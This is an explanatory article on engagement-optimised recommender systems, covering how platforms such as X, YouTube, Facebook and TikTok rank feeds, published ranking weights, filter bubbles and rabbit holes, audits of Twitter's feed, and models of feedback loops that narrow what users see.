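# Engagement-optimised recommender systems: effects on user autonomy and radicalisation

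## What an engagement-optimised recommender is

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user of an online service. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X use these systems to fill their feeds, and shops, music services and dating apps use them too. Social media and video platforms order content mainly by how much engagement they expect each item to get from that user, meaning recorded actions such as clicking, watching, liking, replying and sharing. This is called engagement-optimised ranking. Since the early 2010s critics have suspected that it narrows what people see, leads some of them towards extremist material and in rare cases contributes to violence. Others argue that people choose such material for themselves.

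### How a feed gets its order

A large platform holds far more than anyone could look at, so a recommender selects what to show each user. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) sets out the usual procedure, following a description by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. Moderation removes or flags posts that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts what remains, potentially millions of items, to about 500 that might plausibly interest the user. Ranking scores each of those by how engaging the user will probably find it. Re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole, for instance when one creator has taken all the top places. Public argument about "the algorithm" is mostly about ranking, but candidate generation also affects what users see, because only the posts it selects are ranked.

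The predictions come from records of behaviour. *Recommender Systems* (2026), by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the signals that platforms use: clicks, likes and shares, how long a post stays on the screen, survey answers, age, location, and browsing on other websites. The system uses these signals to estimate how the user will respond to something new, essentially by checking how similar people responded to similar posts. TikTok describes its score as an estimate of how likely a person is to interact with each video. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, predicts, among other things, whether a user will comment on a post and whether friends will comment if the user shares it.

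Meta also asks some users whether a post was "worth your time", and it shows less of the content its systems predict is problematic. Brown quotes Thorburn and colleagues as saying that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement", which is why the definition above includes the word "mainly". The next section covers the weights that determine how much each prediction counts.

Engagement is a proxy for value. *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to the dissemination of illegal and harmful content* (Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence, 2023), a study for the British regulator Ofcom, defined engagement as behaviours "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or other parties. Assuming this correlation is convenient because a platform can record a click immediately and cheaply, while finding out whether the click benefited anyone is much harder.

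### Why an advertising business counts engagement

Engagement is a convenient target largely because of advertising. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which decided an antitrust case in Meta's favour, explains that users pay nothing and that Meta auctions places in each person's feed to advertisers. It reports that Meta's advertising revenue rose from $80 million in 2009 to $161 billion in 2024. The longer people spend scrolling, the more ad places Meta has to sell.

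Ads also reduce the time people spend on a platform. When Facebook withheld ads from a small group of users, they spent 7% longer on it, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the share of posts that are ads to his board as a "tax". Meta therefore adjusts the number of ads each user sees according to how that user reacts to them. Predicted engagement also partly determines the outcome of the ad auction, because Meta charges less for an ad that the user will probably find interesting. A subscription company also wants loyal users, but it doesn't earn more when they spend extra hours on its service in an evening.

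### From newest first to strangers' videos

The simplest feed is chronological and does not score posts. It shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, as early Twitter and Instagram did. It remains the usual baseline for measuring amplification, which is how much more an item appears under one ranking than under a stated comparison. This baseline is not neutral, since it favours whoever posts most often, but anyone can understand it.

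In 2012, YouTube changed what its recommendations were optimised for. The company explained that its search and suggestion features had until then been designed to increase views, which rewarded videos that attracted clicks even if viewers left straight away. The new target was watch time across the whole visit, so the system would also favour videos that led to more viewing afterwards. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* dates the change in suggested videos to August, with search following later. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found, and pointed out that it also meant more revenue for its partners.

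YouTube was trying to increase the time people spent on the site before the announcement. Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who worked on the recommendation engine in 2010 and 2011, wrote in WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop* that this was one of his main tasks. It seemed harmless to him then, but he came to think that the consequences were unintended but "not unpredictable". He made that judgement with hindsight, but it matters for the question of responsibility. According to Fortune (2019), critics inside and outside the company said that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, while a spokeswoman said that the purpose had been to reduce clickbait. Both may well be right, because a forty-minute video can deliver what its title promises and still be offensive.

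Before Facebook's best-known change, in January 2018, its feed already ranked posts by how many people reacted to them, commented or shared. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), head of the News Feed, announced that the system would also predict which posts a person would want to discuss with friends, and would rank those higher. The feed would show more posts from friends and family and less public content from publishers and businesses. Fortune (2018) quoted Zuckerberg as saying that he was changing his product teams' goal from finding "relevant content" to "more meaningful social interactions". The change affected which kinds of engagement counted, but the feed remained engagement-optimised. Mosseri excluded posts that goad people into commenting, but a sincere quarrel is also a back-and-forth discussion, and counting replies doesn't distinguish it from a friendly one.

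TikTok reached the United States in 2018. Its For You feed draws on videos from anyone, largely without relying on a user's friends. According to TikTok (2020), watching a longer video to the end counts as a strong sign of interest, and an account's number of followers is not a direct factor. New users pick a few subjects or get a feed of popular videos, and TikTok begins personalising the feed from their first likes and replays. The District Court found that people spend more than 70% of their time on TikTok in this feed.

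Meta copied the format with Reels, which it launched on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021. By January 2025, Americans were spending 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Those figures come from Meta's records in a lawsuit where resembling TikTok helped Meta's case. But the judge accepted them after a trial of more than six weeks, and the eSafety Commissioner reports the same general shift towards recommended content.

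When a feed consisted of posts from followed accounts, the user chose the pool of posts and the system only ordered it. Now the system also chooses much of the pool. This shift matters as much for interpreting the evidence as it does for the user. Even a sound finding about Facebook in 2015 may be of little use for understanding a feed of strangers' videos.

### The suspicion and the reply

Worry about personalised media is older than ranked feeds. In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte of MIT described a "Daily Me", a newspaper made to fit one reader's tastes, and in 2001 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote about online echo chambers. Eli Pariser, a former director of the campaign group MoveOn.org, gave the worry its modern form in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. He told WNYC Studios that he had made a point of befriending people with different politics on Facebook, then noticed that he hadn't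 seen them there for a long time. He attributed this to Facebook tracking which links he clicked, which were mostly progressive ones. He also said that when two acquaintances searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill, one got news of the spill and the other got stock tips.

In The Marginalian's interview *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser called the bubble "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which personalised filters build for each user. He objected that what people click on is not what they need to know, and that the filtering is mostly invisible. His evidence was thin, since he gave only a few anecdotes and no count of how common such cases were, but the hypothesis was clear enough to test.

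The article *Filter bubble* in the *Internet Policy Review* observes that neither Pariser nor Sunstein clearly defined his own phrase, and that many scholars use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably. Pattrn's glossary also treats them as synonyms. The Reuters Institute's 2022 literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, usefully distinguishes them by cause. An echo chamber is an enclosed media space that magnifies the messages inside it and shields them from rebuttal, however it came about. Someone who gets all their news from a single partisan newspaper has created one by choice. A filter bubble is a narrowed range of content that results from personalisation rather than the user's deliberate choice. Data from one platform therefore can't establish that a person lives in an echo chamber, because the same person may watch the BBC every evening.

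The idea of movement towards more extreme content, which neither term implies, became prominent with an essay by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci in *The New York Times* in March 2018. She had watched political videos on YouTube during the 2016 election. CJR's *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (2018) reported her claim that, whatever kind of political content she searched for, the recommendations were more extreme. According to Maclean's, a new account that played videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders was soon recommended left-wing conspiracy theories, including the claim that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September. Videos about vegetarianism similarly led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging to videos about ultramarathons.

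Tufekci compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving sweeter and fattier food while its customers' tastes adjust. The comparison includes a claim about what YouTube recommends and another about how viewers' tastes change, but her trials could provide evidence only about the recommendations. The trials were informal, and nobody else chose the starting videos or recorded how often the recommendations failed to escalate.

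What she described is usually called a rabbit hole, a sequence of recommendations that leads a user step by step to more extreme content. The phrase appears in the subtitle of her later Scientific American article, *YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm Has a Dark Side*. A person can be in a filter bubble, seeing only gardening videos for years, without going down a rabbit hole. The number of rabbit holes a researcher finds depends heavily on how strict the definition is. Chen and colleagues (2022) set four conditions in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos*. The first was that the user followed a recommendation to a video from a channel the researchers had classed as alternative or extremist. A looser study might count every such recommendation on the screen, including those shown to the channel's existing subscribers.

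The main reply to Pariser and Tufekci is that people choose this material themselves. The Reuters Institute's review offers solid support for this reply in the case of news. In Britain and several other countries, search engines and social media generally led people to slightly more varied news, the opposite of what the filter bubble hypothesis predicts. Studies put between 6% and 8% of the British public in partisan online news echo chambers, which the review attributes primarily to the choices of a small, highly partisan minority. But news is only a small part of what people see online, and much of this evidence predates the shift towards showing people videos from strangers. The eSafety Commissioner accepts that people who look for extreme views will find them however a platform ranks its content, but argues that recommender systems also bring such content to people who were not looking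 for it.

"People choose it" is also ambiguous, because a person's choices can conflict. Pariser chose to befriend conservatives, but he also chose, link by link, to click on something else, and the ranking acted on the clicks. Whether it respected his choice or overrode it depends on which of the two choices should count. This question comes up again in the discussion of autonomy, a person's capacity to form aims and act on them for reasons they would accept as their own.

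### Polarisation, extremism and violence

Much of the dispute over the evidence comes from treating different outcomes as one. Ideological polarisation is disagreement over policy, while affective polarisation is dislike of political opponents as people. The Reuters Institute found that ideological polarisation has declined over the long run in many countries, while affective polarisation has risen in some of them. Extremism is a separate outcome, and Pattrn notes that it has no agreed definition. Pattrn uses the term for the belief that one's own group can survive only through hostile action against another. Radicalisation is the process that leads to extremism. It can be of opinion, when a person comes to hold extremist views, or of action, when a person comes to support or commit violence for them.

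Someone can detest the other party and still hold conventional opinions, and most people with extremist opinions never attack anyone. So an experiment in which a ranked feed makes users colder towards their opponents does not show that the feed produces extremists. An experiment that finds no average change in attitudes among thousands of ordinary users also can't rule out a large effect on a few of them, and those few are the people who matter when studying violence. Even within research on filter bubbles and echo chambers, definitions and measures vary so much that Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, compared them across studies to find out why researchers disagree about whether these phenomena exist.

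### The chain of claims

The full case against engagement-optimised ranking is best treated as a chain of claims, because evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next. The first claim concerns scoring: ranking content by predicted engagement systematically favours some kinds of content over others. The second is narrowing, in which each response feeds the next prediction and the range of what a person sees shrinks. The third is that the person changes, either through a preference shift, meaning a change in wants caused by the recommendations, or through a change in political attitudes. The fourth is that recommendations bring extremist content to people who would not otherwise have seen it, and that for a few of them this exposure leads to extremist belief or violence.

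Some of these links can fail while others hold. A platform might show one extremist video to many people whose feeds are otherwise varied, and a few of them might be receptive to it without any narrowing of their feeds or slow change in their tastes. A platform could also wrong its users by changing what they want, even if none of them ever encountered an extremist. Responsibility depends on causation, on foreseeability (whether a reasonable person in the developers' position would have expected this kind of harm), and on whether the developers' part in the harm was close enough that they should answer for it, morally or legally. Plaintiffs in lawsuits over the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo have argued for legal responsibility.

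## How posts are scored, and what the score leaves out

Whether engagement-optimised ranking favours some kinds of content over others depends first on what goes into the score, which few platforms disclose. The main exception is X, formerly Twitter, which published part of its ranking code in March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, pledged to keep the code current, but Social Media Today reported that X never updated it. X published the code of a new system in January 2026 and a fuller version in May. In August it added the weights, which determine how much each predicted action counts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described the 2023 system as a standard example of what most major platforms use. X's procedure is therefore a fair guide to how the others work, though its weights are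 specific to X.

### One request for a feed

When someone opens the For You feed, X's software loads a record of what they recently liked, replied to and shared, and a list of the accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from two main sources, according to the guide that accompanied the May code (X, 2026). A store called Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts, and a search system called Phoenix finds posts from other accounts. Phoenix converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers. It is trained to give similar numbers to users and the posts they are likely to engage with, and it retrieves the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. X's engineers no longer write rules about which features make a post relevant, because the model learns this from engagement records.

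*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, puts the combined pool at a few thousand posts. X discards duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing muted words.

Phoenix then predicts how this user will respond to each remaining post. Its ranking model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. The model estimates separately how likely the user is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, send it to a friend, report it, follow its author or block its author. It also estimates how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The May guide lists 15 actions, while the August version makes about sixty predictions, according to the walk-through.

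Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates, which makes the scores stable enough to reuse. For three minutes after a request, X can rebuild the feed from stored scores, so refreshing often brings back much the same posts. A post also gets the same initial score whether it would be the first angry post in the feed or the tenth, so any correction for balance has to come later.

### The weighted sum

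The next step turns the predictions into one number:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The symbol Σ means the software multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results. For viewing time, it multiplies the weight by the predicted number of seconds. The table below gives the main weights from August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported all of them except the viewing-time weight, which comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The two accounts agree where they overlap.

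| Predicted response | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to the post | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing in the ordinary way | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Clicking on a link to another site | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
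| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the estimated chance that a particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes and reports other people have already given it. Soon after the release, people misread the weights, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels out 468 likes. X added a note to the code on 14 August to correct this.

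The large negative weights partly make up for how rare the actions are. According to X's note, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Its weight is 468 times as large, so on average predicted reports take less than half as much off a post's score as predicted likes add. Reports would have almost no effect on the order of the feed if their weight were −0.5, but at −234 they matter for the few posts that a given viewer is unusually likely to report.

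X bases some weights on what it wants more of, not only on how rare an action is. For example, it raises the weight on replies from 5 to 20 for original posts when the poster and the user follow each other. The more likely such a post is to get a reply, the more this raises its score.

Including viewing time is also a choice. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter's formula seemed to ignore whether people paused over a post, because people stare at trashy content they would never repost. The August formula gives 125 seconds of predicted viewing as many points as a like predicted with certainty.

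X changes these weights often. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the latest code by a user named Mick, by early December 2026 the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the penalty for "not interested" had grown to −55.72, while the penalty for a report was still −234.

### Two posts compared

In this example of the sum, which uses invented predictions and the August weights, Post A is a travel writer's holiday photograph and Post B is a columnist's provocative remark about immigration. The user follows both authors, but neither follows back, so a reply has its ordinary weight of 5.

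| | Post A: prediction | Post A: points | Post B: prediction | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
| Viewing time | 20 seconds | 0.080 | 30 seconds | 0.120 |
| Report | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0003 | −0.070 |
| **Total** | | **0.132** | | **0.270** |

Post B scores about twice as high as Post A, even though the user is two and a half times as likely to like Post A and three times as likely to report Post B. Most of Post B's points come from the 4% chance of a reply. The formula gives the same credit for a reply that insults the author as for one that thanks them.

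Post B ranks first despite its extra risk of a report. That risk would have to reach about 0.0009, three times the figure in the table, before the two posts scored equally. Post B would also rank first with the higher December weight on likes, by 0.278 to 0.152.

A recent change at X might address this. Mick found that X now labels posts that seem to push people to reply, and according to X's description, labelled posts earn no points for predicted replies. Post B's score would then fall to 0.070, and it would lose. Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force, because the public code does not include the final switch. Like Facebook's exclusion of posts that goad people into commenting, the label may also miss sincere opinions that infuriate people into replying.

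### Adjustments and filters

X adjusts the scores before it fills the feed. If a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, X compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post. X also reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author. The first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and later ones at least 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts by followed accounts, so original posts from followed accounts have an advantage. Post B would still rank above Post A even if it came from a stranger, because it would keep a score of 0.202.

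Two other adjustments help posts that the formula alone might rank low. In the August version, X could lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to about fifteenth or sixteenth place. It also rearranges the list so very similar posts are less likely to appear together, giving up a little predicted engagement for variety.

X then selects 50 posts, checks them for spam, malicious links, graphic violence, abuse and other problems, and displays 35. The checks are stricter for recommended posts; posts from accounts the user follows skip 26 of the rules. A filter that catches nearly all spam will also remove some innocent posts, and X accepts that risk more readily when the user doesn't follow the author. A post can therefore stay visible to its author's followers but disappear from other users' recommendations. X inserts advertisements last and may move ordinary posts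 to keep ads away from offensive content.

X penalises reports heavily, limits repetition, adjusts for unfamiliar authors and removes some harmful material, so its feed is not sorted purely by outrage, as some critics imagine. But none of these measures estimates whether the user will later be glad to have seen a post.

### What the code leaves unknown

The published formula shows which responses X rewards, but not which posts get them. Phoenix learned that from users' behaviour. In 2023 Narayanan pointed out that Twitter could not release its trained models, or the data they were trained on, without violating people's privacy. He considered the data much more important than the code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

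The August release included much more than the one in 2023. Antipov reports that it contains the code X uses to train and run Phoenix, with synthetic data and reduced versions of the model for outsiders to experiment with. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch interview in which X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said that people outside the company could run the ranker themselves. But they cannot learn what X's real users see from a model trained on synthetic users.

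Readers of the code also cannot tell whether X runs exactly what it published. Musk promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Readers could learn little about a post's reach even from an accurate and complete formula. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned against concluding that two to four times as many people saw them. A higher score changes who sees a post, and their reactions change later predictions, so the final effect could be smaller or larger than the multiplier. Researchers have to compare real feeds to find out what ranking favours.

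### Impulse and reflection

People can engage with things they do not value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping the host would take it away. A platform that treats every click as a wish for more may make the same mistake, even if it aims only to make its users happy and sells no advertising.

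Kleinberg and colleagues' model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one; otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. An item has this appeal with probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness". The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

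A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. The unwanted part lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W. Adding the two parts gives:

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose that v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. With no moreishness, the user looks at 10 items on average and gains 5 units of value. If the platform finds content of the same quality but with a moreishness of 0.8, the average session grows to 14 items and the gain falls to 1. If it instead finds content with no moreishness that holds the reflective self's interest for 14 items, the gain rises to 7. The platform records 14 items either way, so it can't tell from session length alone which change it has made.

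If the platform keeps increasing moreishness, sessions reach 15 items when p is five-sixths, and the user gains nothing from them. Beyond that point, the reflective self foresees how the session would go and does not open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only moreishness changes, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net gain. To the platform, engagement seems to improve steadily until the user suddenly quits.

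Compelling content can still be good for the user in this model. A gripping documentary, for example, appeals to both selves. Suppose that, in the same example, the value of each item rises by 0.4 times its moreishness. The user's total gain then climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from zero to 0.5. Beyond that point the gain falls even as engagement keeps rising, and it reaches zero when p is about 0.9 and the average session is nearly 19 items long.

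This shows what could happen and contains no measurements of real users. It assumes that people correctly foresee how a visit will go, and it treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's real ones, which not everyone would accept. It also gives the platform only session length, whereas X can record that someone chose "not interested". That helps, though a person absorbed in moreish content may not stop to press the button. A system that optimised over months could at least detect that people were leaving, but long-horizon optimisation has its own dangers.

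Some evidence suggests that people do divide in roughly this way. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, yet they felt they had spent their time less well and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. The comparison with a guest eating chips mindlessly is therefore imperfect, because these people enjoyed what they chose while reading it and regretted how they had spent the time.

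### An audit of Twitter's feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people posts they said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site. A browser extension copied the first ten posts that the ranked feed would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and rated the emotions each one expressed and the emotions it made them feel. If a post was political, they also rated its slant, its hostility towards the other side, and how it left them feeling about each side. Finally, they said of each post whether they wanted to see others like it on Twitter.

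The comparison with a chronological feed matters because earlier studies had mostly found that angry posts get more engagement, which could happen simply because people follow angry accounts. Here the same person received both sets of posts, so the choice of accounts could not by itself explain a difference.

Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings normally vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one. Ranked posts were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 SD. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political posts. After reading them, participants felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own side. They also felt more of every emotion measured, including happiness and anger. The researchers had predicted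 that ranked posts would make readers happier and less angry, since platforms want people to come back.

The answers about satisfaction are more mixed than critics of engagement ranking often suggest. Overall, participants rated the ranked posts 0.06 SD higher than the chronological ones, but they rated the ranked political posts 0.18 SD lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed. So in politics, at least, the ranking increased time spent while selecting posts that people said they wanted less. That is good evidence for a gap between engagement and stated preference, but the gap was small and did not extend to the feed as a whole.

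The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and rating twenty posts in a survey is unlike scrolling past them. The chronological baseline may also hide part of the effect, because over the years ranking influences which accounts people follow and what authors learn to write, and both affect the chronological feed too. Experiments over weeks or months are needed to test whether such differences between posts produce lasting changes in political attitudes.

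### Users' values and the posts X amplified

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked about people's general values instead of their opinion of each post. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American X users, matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant completed a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that posts expressed. For posts from accounts each participant followed, the researchers measured which values made a post more likely to appear in the For You feed.

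The study compared the order in which a person ranked the 19 values with the order in which they appeared in the posts. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one reverses the other. The average correlation was 0.30 between people's own values and those in the posts available from accounts they followed, but −0.15 between people's values and those the feed's ranking amplified. People had followed accounts that matched their values fairly well, but the ranking tended to pick out posts that matched them less.

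The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A second study found largely the same pattern but a slight positive match for Republicans, so the evidence that X's ranking conflicts with Democrats' values is stronger than the evidence that it conflicts with everyone's. The ranking amplified the values of tradition, obedience to rules, and a safe and stable society, and demoted caring, dependability, and concern for people in general.

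Epstein and colleagues suggest replies as the explanation. The posts people liked and reposted generally matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). The 2023 formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats often reply to object, the system will predict more such replies and show them more posts they object to. Another possible explanation is that posts expressing values closer to Republicans' get more engagement across X, which could affect everyone's recommendations.

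The evidence for the reply explanation is thin. The researchers could match 961 engagement actions, from only 149 participants, with labelled posts. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which suggests about 65 replies in total. Epstein and colleagues call for a larger study that tests the cause directly. Their university's summary, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), was less careful. It reported that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, although the figures for likes and reposts show the opposite.

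The comparison itself is also a problem, because a person's values don't determine which posts they want to read. Someone who cares deeply about refugees may want to know what their opponents are proposing, and a feed full of posts about kindness would be little use to them. The study shows that what X amplified differed from what people said they valued in life, but this is less direct evidence than the answers to Milli and colleagues' question that people would have preferred a different feed. Both audits also predate the system that X published in 2026, and a presidential campaign was under way in 2024. The newer formula still rewards replies, but in August a reply had ten times the weight of a like, far below 27 times.

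### Surveys and other signals

No large platform ranks on engagement alone, so defenders object that critics are attacking a system nobody uses. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms discussed signals other than engagement. The group agreed that many platforms ask users about individual posts, train models to predict the answers and use those predictions in ranking, and that this can make people more likely to keep using a service. X increased its penalty for "not interested" four times between August and December 2026. In October, Musk announced two changes intended to reduce X's reliance on likes, reposts and replies, as Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported.

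A platform can use these other signals and still rank posts mainly by people's impulses. Few people answer surveys or use the controls, so their responses are harder to predict than clicks, and engagement still dominates. In Milli and colleagues' audit, Twitter's ranked feed was angrier than the chronological one, even though the ranking formula already gave weight to negative feedback.

A harder objection is that what people say they want can also mislead. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over surveys, partly because respondents may give the answer that reflects best on them. Almost anyone will tell a researcher that they want accurate and balanced news, but they might not read it, and a feed that people approve of but never open does them no good.

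Milli and colleagues found a different problem when they re-ranked each participant's roughly twenty posts by the participant's answers to the study's question. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it left out posts from the other side and hostility aimed at the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed at about the same level, so people's considered wishes included seeing their opponents criticised. The pool was small, and half of it came from the engagement ranking, so there may have been few polite posts by opponents to choose from.

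This result conflicts with the idea that bias comes only from impulse. In an earlier study of Facebook, Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group compared with ranking by engagement. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be different because people endorse it on reflection. If so, asking users what they want would make their feeds calmer but wouldn't show them more from the other side.

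Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) point out in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* that a platform can't ask people about every post, and that answers about a few posts may not apply to others. Users also often struggle with feed controls because they don't know how their actions affect what they see. Of the 38 young Americans whose preferences the researchers checked, 34 engaged with news in ways that didn't match what they said they wanted. The researchers interviewed 20 of these people, who tended to want reliable news but engage with unreliable posts. They thought a good feed should include more than what people ought to read. When asked to design one for an imaginary person, they favoured accuracy and variety but also kept some entertaining and popular posts.

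## How feedback narrows what a person sees

A platform learns mostly from clicks on things it chose to show. Someone whose feed contains little astronomy has few chances to click on it, so the records suggest that they aren't very interested. The platform retrains its model on those records and shows them even less. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, call this a feedback loop, in which people's choices become training data and the resulting recommendations influence their next choices. The loop can narrow a feed even if the user's tastes never change.

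### A loop with fixed tastes

Suppose a feed covers two topics, and a user clicks on 55% of the posts they see about topic A and 45% of those about topic B. The platform starts with an even mix, then sets each round's mix to match the previous round's clicks. In the first round it shows 500 posts on each topic and records 275 clicks on A and 225 on B, so the second round is 55% A. In effect, the second round counts the user's slight preference twice, once in the mix of posts and again in the clicks, so A's share of the clicks rises to about 60%.

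If A's share in one round is a, then:

A's next share = 0.55a / (0.55a + 0.45(1 − a))

The pattern is clearer in odds, meaning A's share divided by B's. Each round multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. After ten rounds the odds have grown from 1 to about 7.4, which gives A a share of 88%.

| Rounds of retraining | A's share of the feed | Clicks per 100 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0 |
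| 1 | 55% | 50.5 |
| 2 | 60% | 51.0 |
| 5 | 73% | 52.3 |
| 10 | 88% | 53.8 |
| 20 | 98% | 54.8 |

The user still clicks on 45% of the B posts they see. By the tenth round, the platform has removed about three-quarters of the B posts from the feed and gained fewer than four clicks per hundred posts shown.

The feed narrows partly because the platform counts clicks without adjusting for how often it showed each topic. If it divided clicks by showings, it would get 55% for A and 45% for B every time, and a feed mixed in proportion to those rates would stay at 55% A. But a ranked feed puts the highest-scoring posts first rather than mixing topics in proportion to their click rates. If every A post scored 0.55 and every B post 0.45, A would fill the feed at once, even without a feedback loop. B still appears in real feeds because scores vary from post to post, and a good post about B can outrank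 a dull one about A.

Even a user who likes both topics equally can end up with a lopsided feed. If they happen to click on 30 A posts and 20 B posts in the first round, the next round is 60% A, and nothing in the rule returns the mix to an even split.

### What slows the loop down

Platforms show some items that they don't expect to do well, partly to test that expectation. This is called exploration, and a small amount has a large effect. If the platform in the example split a tenth of the feed evenly between the topics, A's share would level off at 79%, and if it split a fifth that way, at 67%.

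Boredom also limits this narrowing. Suppose the user's click rate on A fell by five percentage points for every ten points that A's share of the feed rose above half. Once A reached 70% of the feed, the user would click on both topics at the same rate, and A's share would stop growing. New events and hobbies also interrupt the feedback loop, because the user's past clicks don't predict interest in them well.

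Platforms can impose variety, as X does when it lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) lists other methods, including re-ranking for diversity and rewarding recommendations that pleasantly surprise people, but objects that users can neither see nor control them. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) explains that recommenders also tend to favour popular items over niche ones, which reduces diversity further than the feedback loop alone would.

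*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) derives mathematically when a feedback loop becomes degenerate, meaning that a user's interest in an item moves without limit from where it began. The model drops the assumption of fixed tastes, so a user's interest in an item can rise or fall after each showing. The two-topic example would never count as degenerate, however lopsided the feed became, because the user's interests don't change.

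Degeneracy is weak if a user's interest moves arbitrarily far from where it started but may come back, and strong if it moves away permanently. Roughly, weak degeneracy occurs if the system keeps showing an item indefinitely and each showing has some chance of appreciably changing the user's interest. Strong degeneracy also requires reinforcement, meaning that high interest tends to grow and low interest tends to shrink.

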